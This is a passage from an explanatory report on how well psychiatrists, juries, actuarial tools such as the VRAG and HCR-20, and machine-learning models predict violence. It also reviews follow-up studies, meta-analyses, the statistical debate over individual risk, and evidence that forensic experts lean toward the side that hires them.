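| Unfit defendants | 96 | 14.0% | 3 |

The percentages are positive predictive values, so "one in three" is the share of people judged dangerous who later turned out to be violent. The words "no more than" make it an upper limit. It probably came from Kozol's 34.7%, the highest figure if we leave out Patuxent, which also counted nonviolent offenses.

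A positive predictive value doesn't measure how often the clinicians were right about the people they cleared. Mossman points out that Kozol's team cleared 386 people, of whom 92% were not violent. About a third of the people the team flagged became violent, more than four times the rate among those it cleared. Only 11% of the whole group became violent, so being right that often about the people it flagged took some skill.

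The psychiatrists in the study of unfit defendants showed no such skill. Of the people they had called dangerous, 14% were rearrested for a violent offense, compared with 16% of the people they had called safe. Both results fit "no more than one out of three", so a judge can't tell from that phrase whether an expert's opinion is informative. The phrase does mean that if a judge confines everyone such experts call dangerous, most of those people would not have been violent, or at least would not have been caught.

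### Violence that nobody recorded

Some of the people counted as false positives must have committed violence without being charged. Monahan cites a survey of eight American cities in which victims reported only 40 to 50% of violent crimes to the police. The police charged someone in 27% of reported robberies. Together, these figures suggest that about one robbery in eight led to a charge.

Most of the predictions could have been right only if the records left out most of the violent patients. In the Baxstrom sample, 20% of patients had a recorded assault, so for the true figure to be over 50%, the records would have to omit more than three in five violent patients. That is hard to believe when so many of them lived on hospital wards, where nurses wrote reports. For the Dixon patients, the records would have to omit almost three quarters. This is a little easier to believe for people living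 outside hospital, although someone who is repeatedly violent over four years has several chances to get caught. Better records would also reveal more violence among people judged safe, so they wouldn't necessarily make the experts look more skilled.

The results also depend on which offenses researchers count. Monahan describes one attempt to predict assaultive behavior in which 16% of the predictions came true if the researchers counted only homicide, assault, rape and attempts at these. Adding kidnapping and other sex offenses raised the figure to 22.6%. Also adding robbery, weapons offenses and disturbing the peace raised it to 53%.

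A psychiatrist and a researcher may also mean different things by "dangerous". Monahan gives the example of a psychiatrist who thinks writing bad checks is harmful enough to justify confinement, an issue in a 1960 federal case. If the patient then writes bad checks, the psychiatrist was right, but a researcher who counts only assaults will record a false positive. This helps defend the psychiatrist's prediction but does less to justify the confinement, since few people would lock someone up for years to prevent a bad check.

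### Texans who left death row

Researchers studying the Baxstrom and Dixon cases had to treat a hospital's refusal to release someone as a prediction of violence, whereas Texas juries made explicit predictions when they answered the question about future violence. Marquart and colleagues found 92people whom juries had judged a continuing threat but who left death row between 1974 and 1988. In most cases, the state reduced the sentence after appeals courts objected to how Texas chose juries or to the evidence it used, as in *Estelle v. Smith*. The researchers compared them with 107 people convicted of capital murder who got life sentences because their juries had not found them dangerous.

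The two groups had nearly identical records. In the first group, 18% had an earlier conviction for a violent crime, compared with 17% in the second. About half of each group had killed someone during a robbery. The defendants' records don't seem to explain why the juries reached different answers.

The former death row prisoners spent an average of 6.3 years among ordinary prisoners. They committed 1.61 serious violent offenses per 100 prisoners per year, and the comparison group committed 2.60, so the people juries had called dangerous were, if anything, slightly less violent. The rate for all Texas prisoners was 11.66, but comparing either group with that figure makes the group look better than it should, because more than nine tenths of those offenses were striking an officer. Rates of assault on other prisoners with a weapon were practically the same, at 0.72 for the former death row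 prisoners, 0.90 for the comparison group and 0.69 for all Texas prisoners.

Two of the 92 killed again. Noe Beltran took part in a gang murder in prison in 1988 and received a second death sentence. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals had overturned his first because it found too little evidence that he would be dangerous. Kenneth Stogsdill left prison in 1980, moved to California and had committed another murder by 1985. That murder resembled the crime that had first put him on death row.

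Nobody in the comparison group killed again. If two killers were placed at random among the 199 people, both would end up in the former death row group about 21% of the time, so the difference could easily be luck. Executing everyone in the former death row group would have prevented both murders, but also killed 90 people who had not killed again by the end of the study. Another man who left death row, Randall Dale Adams, had almost certainly not committed the original murder. James Grigson, the psychiatrist who testified against Barefoot, had told Adams's jury that Adams would be dangerous.

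The study also includes 19 people whose juries said yes to the question about future violence but who got life because of their answers to the other questions. Adding them to everyone else with a life sentence gives a second test:

| Jury's answer on future violence | Prisoners | Violent in prison | Not violent in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 19 | 4 (21%) | 15 |
| No | 85 | 10 (12%) | 75 |
| Could not agree | 22 | 2 (9%) | 20 |

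Leaving out those that could not agree, the juries predicted correctly for 79 of 104 prisoners, or 76%. Predicting that none of the 104 would be violent would have been correct for 90 of them, or 87%. The juries correctly predicted violence by four of the 14 prisoners who were violent.

But as in the example of 1,000 people, that blanket prediction would have missed every violent prisoner. The prisoners whom juries judged dangerous had almost twice the rate of violence of the others, which Marquart and colleagues concede could indicate some predictive power.

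This is weak evidence, because juries picking 19 of the 104 at random would have included four or more of the violent prisoners nearly a quarter of the time. If two of the four had not been violent, the flagged group's rate of violence would have fallen to 11%, slightly below that of the prisoners judged safe. The comparison of the 92 and the 107 pointed the other way.

The 92 were also not a random sample of death row. Prosecutors supported many of the commutations because they feared losing an expensive retrial, and the study left out everyone whom Texas had executed or still held on death row. If those people were more dangerous, the results for the 92 would understate how accurately juries had predicted dangerousness.

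### Is prison a fair test?

Guards, locked doors and the threat of solitary confinement all suppress violence, so a prosecutor could argue that a quiet prison record doesn't refute a prediction of violence. Texas's highest criminal court has taken a similar view. According to *Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence* (Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham, 2013), the court wants jurors to ask whether the defendant would be a threat "whether in or out of prison", regardless of how long he would spend inside.

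Grigson's predictions often covered prison, however. In a 1978 case that Marquart and colleagues quote, he told the jury, "No matter where he is, he will kill again." The prison record directly tests that claim. Reidy and colleagues object that a prediction about what someone would do if free can't be tested if he will never be released. And if prison is what keeps these people from being violent, a life sentence already provides most of the protection the jury wants.

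Texas allowed parole from life sentences at the time, so behavior outside prison was still relevant for the 92. Only 12 of them were released, including Stogsdill, and Marquart and colleagues considered that number too small to support any conclusion.

Texas Defender Service's *Deadly Speculation* (2004) opens with Gerald Mason, who killed two California police officers in 1957 and escaped. Almost any jury would have called him dangerous at the time, but he lived in South Carolina for more than 45 years, raised a family and committed no further crimes, with no prison to restrain him. This is a single case, chosen by an organization of death penalty defense lawyers.

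The report's main evidence comes from the disciplinary records of Texans who were sentenced to death after experts for the state predicted they would be violent. It concludes that such experts were "much more likely to be wrong than right". The psychologist John Edens worked on the report, and in 2005 he and several colleagues published a study that seems to use the same data, since it divides the prisoners into the same three groups. Reidy and colleagues, summarizing that study, list 65 men who had been executed, 42 who were still on death row and 48 who had left it. The error rates in their summary imply that eight of the 155, or about 5%, had committed an assault that caused an injury needing more than first aid. None had killed anyone in prison.

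Including the executed men deals with the worry that only the safest people get off death row, but it makes the other problem worse, because death row gives a prisoner fewer chances to hurt anyone. The study also has no comparison group of people judged safe, so it can show that the predictions were usually wrong but not whether they were better than chance.

Two later studies include a comparison group. In one, a 2009 study of federal prisoners, juries had predicted violence for 34 people and rejected the prediction for 38. Over about six years, two people in each group committed a serious assault. One of the 34 killed someone.

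Reidy and colleagues did the second study themselves in Oregon, which had copied the Texas question about future violence. They followed 115 men convicted of aggravated murder for an average of 15.3 years, long enough to answer the objection that the violence might not have happened yet. About 10% of the men juries had called dangerous were violent in prison, as were about 10% of the others. More than 90% of the assaults caused minor injuries or none. The researchers argue that unrecorded violence is a much smaller problem for the worst attacks, because prisons nearly always find out about a killing or serious injury and who was responsible.

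Fifty of the Oregon men had death sentences, and closer supervision could have hidden a real difference between the groups. A 2011 study partly avoids this problem by following 111 Texans who had left death row and then spent an average of 8.4 years among ordinary prisoners. In about 18 years, including their time on death row, nine of them committed a serious assault, and none killed anyone or caused a life-threatening injury.

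## Studies of clinical judgment and actuarial tools

The juries and hospital psychiatrists in the follow-up studies made their predictions without a formula. By the time of *Barefoot*, psychologists had been arguing for almost thirty years that a formula would usually predict more accurately than an expert. They had a lot of evidence, although most of it wasn't about violence.

### Meehl's argument for formulas

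Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, argued in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) that a formula would usually be better than a clinician at combining facts about a person into a prediction. He pointed out that collecting the facts is a separate task, and that someone can be good at one and bad at the other. An experienced clinician may be the best person to notice that a patient is distrustful or drinks heavily, but once the clinician has written this down, a formula can combine it with everything else in the file.

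A formula's weights come from records of what happened to earlier people. A clinician estimates from memory how much a previous assault matters compared with a drinking problem, often without learning how earlier patients turned out. Richard Coons, the psychiatrist in *Coble*, had never checked what happened to the people he had assessed. A formula also gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a clinician may not if he is tired or his last patient attacked someone.

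Meehl found about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical formula, on outcomes such as parole violations, success in training and recovery from psychosis. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

He accepted that some facts justify overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies this week, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula. The same applies to a man with a terrible record of assaults who is now paralyzed. But a clinician who may overrule the formula whenever a case seems special will probably find many special cases. Overruling it improves the predictions only if the clinician is right in those cases more often than the formula is.

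In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues collected 136 comparisons of expert judgment and formulas from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16%. Formulas were more accurate even when the experts were experienced, and experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interview material.

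That last result complicates one objection to the testimony in *Barefoot*. The APA complained that the two psychiatrists had never examined Barefoot. An examination surely matters for a diagnosis, but it might not have improved their predictions, since an interview also leaves vivid impressions that are easy to overrate.

A 10% advantage is fairly modest, and in many of these studies it made little difference which method people used.

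### Clinicians against chance

Clinicians' predictions can be less accurate than a formula's and still be informative. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*, tested how well clinicians in the emergency department of a city psychiatric hospital predicted violence. The researchers matched 357 patients whom the clinicians thought likely to be violent with other patients of the same age, race, sex and admission status. For six months they interviewed the patients and people who knew them well, and checked official records. They counted as violence any incident in which a patient laid hands on someone or made a threat with a weapon.

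By this measure, 53% of the patients who had worried the clinicians were violent, compared with 36% of the others. Young men are more violent than most people, so a clinician could normally beat chance just by flagging them. The matching ruled that out here, so the clinicians must have noticed something else. The study also avoids the main weakness of the Baxstrom and Dixon research, because its measure of violence didn't depend on somebody calling the police.

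But the clinicians predicted violence by women no better than chance, perhaps because they expected violence mainly from men. More than a third of the patients who had not worried them were violent, so a judge could not have treated the lack of a warning as a sign of safety.

*Assessing Predictions of Violence* (Mossman, 1994) reanalyzed 58 data sets from 44 studies, using a method that doesn't depend on the base rate of violence. Across these data sets, clinicians predicted violence substantially better than chance. Past behavior alone seemed to predict long-term violence better than clinical judgment did, and possibly better than formulas tested on new cases.

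In a later article, Mossman gave average AUCs for clinicians of 0.69 over three to seven days, 0.72 over one to six months and 0.67 over three to five years. Justice Blackmun had argued in *Barefoot* that psychiatrists predict the next few days much better than the next decade. Mossman's averages fit poorly with that claim and give little reason to treat short-term predictions as more reliable evidence. They don't refute it, though, because no study followed anyone for a decade and the four long-term studies ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.82. Most of these studies also recorded only yes-or-no recommendations, so Mossman had to make assumptions to turn them into AUCs.

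Mossman plausibly suggests that this is because a patient's mood and immediate plans affect behavior for only a few days, while age, drinking habits and a tendency to drop out of treatment affect it for years.

*Clinical versus actuarial predictions of violence of patients with mental illnesses*, by Gardner, Lidz and colleagues, compares clinicians' concern about violence with a formula, using data from a six-month study of emergency patients. The formula produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. The researchers built it from the same outcomes it was supposed to predict, which gives any formula an unfair advantage, but they applied a statistical correction.

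### How the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide works

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is probably the best-known actuarial tool for violence in general. Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey built it in the early 1990s from the files of a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario, Canada. They started with 618 violent offenders who later had a chance to reoffend, and found that 192 (31%) had been violent again.

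They then compared about 50 facts from the men's files with these outcomes. Many of the facts overlapped, since a man who had done badly at school, for example, might also have drunk heavily. The researchers used regression, a statistical method that estimates what each fact adds once the others are known, and kept only 12 of them.

The points for each item depended on how far the rate of violence among men with a given answer differed from the average. An answer gained roughly one point for every five percentage points above the average and lost one for every five below. An answer scored +3, for example, if the rate among men with that answer was about 15 percentage points above average.

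Take an invented man who seriously injured another man in a fight at the age of 24:

| Item | His answer | Points | Possible points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived with both parents until 16 | No | +3 | −2 to +3 |
| Problems at elementary school | Moderate | +2 | −1 to +5 |
| Alcohol problems | Several signs | +1 | −1 to +2 |
| Ever married | No | +1 | −2 to +1 |
| Nonviolent criminal record | Minor | 0 | −2 to +3 |
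| Failed on an earlier conditional release | No | 0 | 0 to +3 |
| Age at the offense | 24 | +2 | −5 to +2 |
| Injury to the victim | Hospital treatment | 0 | −2 to +2 |
| Any female victim | No | +1 | −1 to +1 |
| Personality disorder | Yes | +3 | −2 to +3 |
| Schizophrenia | No | +1 | −3 to +1 |
| Score on a psychopathy checklist | 20 out of 40 | 0 | −5 to +12 |
| **Total** | | **+14** | −26 to +38 |

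The evaluator then looks up what happened to the men in the same band of scores. Imrey and Dawid (2014), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reprint the results:

| Score | Men | Violent again |
|---|---|---|
| −22 or less | 11 | 0 (0%) |
| −21 to −15 | 71 | 6 (8%) |
| −14 to −8 | 101 | 12 (12%) |
| −7 to −1 | 111 | 19 (17%) |
| 0 to +6 | 116 | 41 (35%) |
| +7 to +13 | 96 | 42 (44%) |
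| +14 to +20 | 74 | 41 (55%) |
| +21 to +27 | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| +28 or more | 9 | 9 (100%) |

So the invented man belongs to a band in which 55% of the men were violent again. If his victim had died, he would have scored +12 and fallen into the 44% band. A jury would find the lower score perverse, because the formula measures only how often such men were violent again, not what they deserve. Men who had killed reoffended less often than the rest of this group, perhaps because many had killed a relative in circumstances that were unlikely to recur.

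Schizophrenia lowers the score for a similar reason. The item compares men with schizophrenia to other offenders in the same hospital, many of whom had personality disorders and long criminal records, so the lower score doesn't mean that schizophrenia makes people safer.

The rates rise with every band, and the AUC is about 0.76. A court's errors would depend on the cutoff score it chose. If it confined everyone with +14 or more, it would hold 112 men, 72 of whom (64%) were violent again, but it would miss 120 of the 192 men who were. If it confined everyone with 0 or more, it would miss only 37, but 169 of the 324 men it held would not have been violent again.

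Even this tool depends partly on clinical judgment. To complete the checklist in the last row, an evaluator rates traits such as lack of remorse, and the result can move the total by 17 points. Experts hired by opposing sides can therefore disagree considerably about the same person's score.

### How the HCR-20 differs

The HCR-20 (Historical, Clinical, Risk Management-20) is the most widely studied tool for structured professional judgment. Christopher Webster and colleagues published it in Canada in 1995 and revised it two years later. Ten of its items cover the person's history, including earlier violence, employment problems and substance use. Five cover the person's present condition, including active symptoms and lack of insight, and five cover future risks, including unrealistic plans and lack of personal support.

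In the 1997 version of the HCR-20, the evaluator rates each item 0 (absent), 1 (possibly or partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The evaluator then decides whether the person's risk is low, moderate or high, whereas an actuarial tool would add up the ratings and give a percentage. The evaluator can rate someone with only a few risk factors as high risk if one of them is a detailed plan to kill a former partner.

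This answers Meehl's broken-leg problem. The HCR-20 also has the practical advantage of directing attention to things that a hospital can change, for example by finding the man somewhere to live away from the people he used to drink with. Nearly everything in the VRAG was fixed by the time he arrived at the hospital, so a low score can support his release, but a high one gives little idea of what to do about it.

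The drawback is that nobody can trace exactly how an evaluator got from the 20 ratings to a judgment of "high" risk. Two evaluators could agree on every item and still reach different conclusions. Researchers have often avoided this problem by adding up the ratings and testing the total, so many studies of the HCR-20 tested a procedure that goes against the instructions in its manual.

### Why the tools are better at finding safe people

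Fazel, Singh and colleagues (*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, 2012) reviewed nine of the most common risk assessment tools, including the VRAG, the HCR-20 and Static-99, the sexual-offending tool from the commitment cases. They combined 73 samples totalling 24,847 people in 13 countries. They left out the studies in which developers had first built the actuarial tools, because these tend to exaggerate accuracy. About 24% of the people went on to offend, over an average of roughly four years.

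For tools that predict violence, the median AUC was 0.72. Among the people who became violent, 92% had been rated moderate or high risk. But only 36% of those who did not become violent had been rated low. The median base rate in these samples was 32%, so we can work out roughly what would happen with 1,000 people:

| | Became violent | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated moderate or high | 294 | 435 | 729 |
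| Rated low | 26 | 245 | 271 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

In the invented table, about 40% of the people rated moderate or high became violent, and about 90% of those rated low did not. These figures are close to the real medians of 41% and 91% that Fazel and colleagues found.

The tools look much better at clearing people than at flagging them because they flag nearly three quarters of everyone. A group that large can't differ much from the average, and its rate of violence is only eight percentage points above the 32% for the whole sample. The low-risk group is small enough to differ more, and its rate is about 10%. The 91% accuracy in clearing people also partly reflects the fact that 68% of the whole sample was not violent.

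Fazel and colleagues also calculated that a hospital would have to detain about two people rated moderate or high risk to prevent one from becoming violent, and could release about ten people rated low risk before one became violent. They concluded that the evidence did not support using the tools alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release, but that the tools might help screen out people at low risk.

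This would reverse how courts have mostly used predictions. In death penalty and commitment cases, the state offers a prediction that someone is dangerous as a reason to execute or confine them, and the tools are weakest at making that prediction. They are better at identifying some of the prisoners and patients whom the state could release. But the tools would still miss most of these people, since 435 of the 680 harmless people in the table did not get a low rating. The lack of a low rating is therefore weak evidence that a person is dangerous.

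Tools for predicting sexual offending were wrong more often about the people they flagged. Only 23% of those rated moderate or high risk were found to have committed another sexual offense, largely because fewer people in those samples reoffended sexually. Some of the other 77% may have committed offenses that were never discovered.

The researchers found no sign that actuarial tools were more accurate than structured professional judgment. This may be consistent with Meehl's findings, because he compared formulas with experts who had no fixed list of things to look for. Much of a formula's advantage may come from making everyone consider the same relevant facts. Most of the samples involved only one tool, so differences between the groups of people could be hiding a real difference in accuracy between the methods.

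Treatment could also distort the results. If a hospital gives extra help to a patient with a high rating and he stays out of trouble, the rating counts as a mistake even though it correctly identified someone who needed help. Fazel and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing studies that assessed people in advance with studies that scored old files, where the score could not have affected treatment. They found no difference, but still wanted clinical trials to test for the effect directly.

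Clinicians would learn almost nothing about most patients even from a more accurate tool. Mossman imagined using a tool with an AUC of 0.83, better than nearly anything on the market, on 320 patients, a quarter of whom would become violent. If a clinician wanted a high-risk group in which 75% became violent and a low-risk group in which only 4% did, the tool would put 36 patients in the high-risk group and 96 in the low-risk group. The other 188 would have a 26% risk, almost the same as the 25% risk before testing.

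### Newer tests and machine learning

The results have not improved much since. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 people after they left secure psychiatric hospitals. Its main results combine only independent tests with more than 100 people. The average AUC for new violent offenses was 0.69 for both the VRAG and the second version of the HCR-20. Static-99, which was designed mainly for sexual offenses, averaged 0.64 for violent offenses and 0.66 for sexual ones.

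The ten historical items of the HCR-20 had an average AUC of 0.72 on their own, slightly higher than all twenty items together. The difference is well within the margin of error, and only three studies tested the shorter version. The other ten items, which cover a patient's present and future, don't seem to have added much to the ranking of patients by risk, but they may still be useful for planning treatment because clinicians can act on them.

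The quality of the research is a bigger concern. Ogonah and colleagues judged that 49 of the 50 studies had a high risk of bias, mostly because of how the researchers analyzed their data. Nearly all the studies also counted only recorded new offenses, which leaves out any the police never heard about.

More complicated formulas might do better. In machine learning, a program searches a large set of examples for patterns that predict an outcome, and it can use combinations of facts that no researcher would think to test. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 "black box" models, whose inner workings are hard for people to follow, from 38 studies with more than two million people in total. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

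An AUC of 0.99 would mean almost perfect ranking. No ordinary tool has come close to that, and there are good reasons to doubt the figure. Half of the models were built on data with fewer than ten violent people for each fact they used, when the usual recommendation for this kind of model is more than 20. With so few cases, a program can easily pick up coincidences. If all three violent men in a small sample happened to be left-handed, the program might treat left-handedness as a warning sign, which would predict violence well in that sample but not elsewhere. In six of the studies, some of the facts used for the prediction may also have been part of the definition of the outcome.

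The obvious remedy is to test a model on people from another place or time. Only three of the 38 studies did this, and one of them found that its models did not generalize very well. Kozhevnikova and colleagues rated 31 of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Machine learning may eventually predict violence better than a 12-item checklist, but these studies don't show that it does so yet. A court that replaced a checklist with machine learning would also give up the checklist's main legal advantage, which is that a defense lawyer can read it.

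### Can untrained people match a formula?

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid raised a different doubt in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They used the same Florida records that had started the dispute over whether COMPAS was fair to Black defendants. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants, listing sex, age, current charge and criminal record. The participants guessed whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years and learned after each guess whether they were right.

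The average participant was correct about 62% of the time. The majority vote of the 20 people who had read the same description was correct 67% of the time, and COMPAS was correct about 65% of the time. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS, which can use 137 pieces of information.

James Grigson said that any man off the street would make the same predictions as he did, and he may have been right, at least about ordinary reoffending.

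In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment. Under the original conditions, people and formulas were again about equally accurate. When the researchers stopped telling participants whether each guess was right, the formulas did clearly better, probably because the feedback had been teaching people how common reoffending was. The formulas also did better when both they and the participants had more information about each defendant. People seem to get distracted by minor facts, which a formula can give a small weight.

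The changed conditions are closer to real life, where a judge reads a long report and may wait years to learn what the defendant went on to do, if ever. The later study is therefore the better guide to whether judges should have a formula available, though its participants weren't judges either. But it doesn't refute the other finding, that two facts predict as well as COMPAS. If they do, a court has little reason to accept the secrecy of a commercial product.

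### Does a group's rate apply to one person?

All of these tools give the rate for a group, and a defendant can object that the group's rate doesn't describe him. Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke turned this objection into a statistical argument in 2007. They accepted that a tool might estimate a group's rate tolerably well, but argued that the margin of error for one person was so wide that the results were "virtually meaningless". Lawyers and psychologists have often cited the argument since. The statisticians Imrey and Dawid examined it in detail and concluded that it is wrong.

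Hart and colleagues used a standard formula for the margin of error around a percentage. If researchers observe a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* people, the formula gives a range that should include the true rate 95% of the time:

range = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

In the middle band of the VRAG, 41 of 116 men were violent again, so *p* is 35% and *n* is 116. The formula gives a range of 27 to 44%. A smaller sample would give a wider range. Hart and colleagues reasoned that one person is a sample of one, so they kept *p* at 35% and set *n* to 1. The range became 3 to 91%, which would be useless in court.

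The calculation assumes a rate of 35% in a sample of one, which is impossible because *p* in such a sample is either 0 or 100%. The formula is also an approximation that breaks down in tiny samples. Most importantly, it estimates a range for the rate in the group, whatever the value of *n*. Setting *n* to 1 shows roughly how little we would know about that rate if the researchers had watched only one member of the group, when in fact they watched 116.

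Imrey and Dawid show that no formula can find the margin of error for one person's own risk, at least with this sort of data. Suppose everyone in one group has a 60% risk of violence, while in another group 60% of the people are certain to be violent and the rest never will be. If researchers pick two people at random from either group and follow them once, there is a 36% chance that both turn out to be violent, a 48% chance that only one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. Because these figures are the same for both groups, the results can't show which kind of group the people came from, however many of them the researchers follow.

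Repeated observation would distinguish the two groups. Over five separate periods, a person in the first group would usually be violent in some and peaceful in others, while a person in the second would be violent in all of them or peaceful in all of them. Doctors can estimate one patient's risk of migraine because the patient has many weeks with and without one, but courts cannot repeatedly release the same person to collect such observations.

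Neither a tool nor a psychiatrist can give a margin of error for an individual's own risk. If courts insisted on one, they would have to give up every kind of prediction. Imrey and Dawid point out that a tool can be useful without such a margin. If courts confine people from a group with a 76% rate of violence instead of people from a group with an 8% rate, they will prevent more violence and detain fewer harmless people, even though nobody can tell which members of either group were the exceptions.

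Hart and colleagues had a better point about small samples. Only nine men were in the top band of the VRAG, and although all nine were violent again, the confidence interval for that band's rate of violence runs from 70 to 100%. Many neighboring bands have overlapping intervals, so they thought the VRAG separated only three levels of risk. Imrey and Dawid narrowed the intervals by assuming that risk rises smoothly with the score, and counted five levels for the VRAG and four for Static-99.

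That assumption is reasonable, but it can produce estimates that differ from the observed rates. In one Static-99 sample, 14 of the 107 men with the lowest possible score reoffended, or 13%. The smoothed range for that score is 5 to 10%, which excludes the observed rate. The difference may be due to chance, or the lowest scorers may be a little riskier than a smooth curve allows.

Another form of the defendant's objection is still valid, because every person belongs to many groups at once. The invented man with 14 points is in a VRAG band with a 55% rate of violent reoffending, but he is also an unmarried 24-year-old with a minor criminal record. A different tool would put him in a different group and might give a quite different percentage. Imrey and Dawid concede that there may be no objective reason to prefer one tool's answer. They suggest calling such a figure "individualized" rather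 than individual, because it comes from the records of other people. An expert who tells a jury that "his risk is 55%" hides the source of the figure. It would be more accurate to say that 55% of the men with similar scores in an Ontario study were violent again.

### The same score in a different place

The Ontario men's record is a better guide to a new defendant who resembles them and is in similar circumstances. The VRAG had an AUC of about 0.76 in the original sample, but its AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.74 in the four independent studies that Ogonah and colleagues combined. Some loss is normal, because a formula always fits the people it came from a bit too well. The rest probably comes from differences between the groups.

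The clearest gap in the research is women, who made up only 12% of the people in the studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed. The two studies that included only women typically found lower AUCs than studies of mostly men. None of the research came from a poorer country. A tool can also become less accurate over time, as happened with Illinois's parole tables, because policing, drug use and the general level of violence change. An institution that applies a tool developed on one population to another has to check that the tool still works there, which the Canadian prison service failed to do for Jeffrey Ewert.

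The percentages given for each score are even less reliable than the ranking. Fazel and colleagues found that the share of flagged people who became violent was below 27% in a quarter of the samples and above 60% in another quarter. The samples differed in the tools used, the length of the study and the definition of violence, but also in the base rate of violence.

The invented man's band contained 21% of the Ontario men who were violent again and 8% of those who weren't. Ogonah and colleagues report that about 12% of patients commit another violent offense in the first two years after discharge. If he were leaving a hospital with that rate, his band would include about 26 of the 120 violent patients in every 1,000 and 68 of the 880 others. His risk would then be about 27% instead of 55%, even if the VRAG ranked these patients as well as it ranked the men in Ontario. Part of the drop comes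 from counting only two years, but an evaluator who quoted the manual's 55% would still be giving the court twice the right figure for that period. Researchers can catch this kind of mistake by checking calibration, but only one of the 50 studies in the review reported it.

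## Experiments and surveys on experts, judges and jurors

If an evaluator gives a court a percentage twice as high as it should be, the error does little harm as long as someone notices it. In *Barefoot*, Justice White assumed that cross-examination and opposing experts would let jurors spot such mistakes. Researchers have since tested most parts of that assumption, and it has not held up well.

### Experts who think they work for opposite sides

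Experts hired by opposing sides often disagree, but this doesn't prove that being hired changed anyone's opinion. A prosecutor may look for a psychologist who already finds most offenders dangerous. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ran an experiment to rule this out, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and randomly chose which side each expert would believe they were working for.

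Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the deception. The researchers offered experts free training on two instruments if they would come back a few weeks later to score files for an out-of-state "justice system". The instruments were the Static-99R, a revision of Static-99, and the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), the 40-point checklist that supplies one of the VRAG's 12 items. When the experts returned, a retired lawyer talked to them for about 15 minutes, posing as a prosecutor to half and as a defense lawyer to the other half. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the supposed defense lawyer might say that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and in either role the lawyer hinted at more paid work. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the case was fake.

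On the PCL-R, the prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defense's experts. The gap on the Static-99R was smaller. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports both gaps as effect sizes (*d*), which divide the difference between two averages by the usual spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, *d* also determines the chance that a random prosecution expert scores an offender higher than a random defense expert. With no bias, that chance would be 50%.

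| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size (*d*) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Chance that the prosecution's expert gives the higher score | 65 to 73% | 54 to 62% |
| Pairs in which the prosecution's score was much higher | 29% | 18 to 20% |

"Much higher" means a difference of more than six points on the PCL-R, and of more than twice the instrument's normal margin of error on the Static-99R. The average differences on the Static-99R were not statistically significant.

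Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that a six-point gap in the prosecution's favor should normally occur in fewer than 3% of pairs. But allegiance probably doesn't explain all of the rise to 29%. A three-point difference and a *d* of about 0.7 imply that scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. With that spread, around 16% of pairs would show such a gap even if no expert favored the side that hired them. The experts disagreed much more than the instrument's reputation suggests, and allegiance also shifted their scores toward the side that hired them.

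The PCL-R probably drifted more because it leaves more to the expert's judgment. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* attributes the problem especially to the items about personality and emotion. If an offender says he is sorry, one expert may hear remorse and another manipulation. Experts have much less to disagree about when they count his convictions.

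An expert can still slant the result of a simple instrument after adding up the points. Evaluators using the Static-99R have some choice about which group of past offenders to compare a man with. *Adversarial allegiance* (2015), a blog post about Murrie and Boccaccini's later review of this research, reports that prosecution experts were far more likely to favor the "high-risk" comparison group, which makes the same score look worse. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* reports that prosecution evaluators leaned toward ten-year reoffending rates, while defense evaluators preferred five-year rates and were more willing to mention margins of error. All of these figures can be correct, so a lawyer can't detect the slant by checking only the arithmetic.

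### Allegiance in real trials

The gap was larger in real cases. In an earlier study of 23 sexual violence trials in Texas, Murrie and colleagues found that prosecution experts gave average PCL-R scores of about 24, while defense experts gave the same men about 18. Agreement between opposing experts was 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.89 in the instrument's manual.

If the two studies are comparable, a 15-minute talk with a lawyer produced about half of the gap found in court. The rest may come from longer contact with lawyers, different information about the offender, or lawyers choosing experts who already agree with them.

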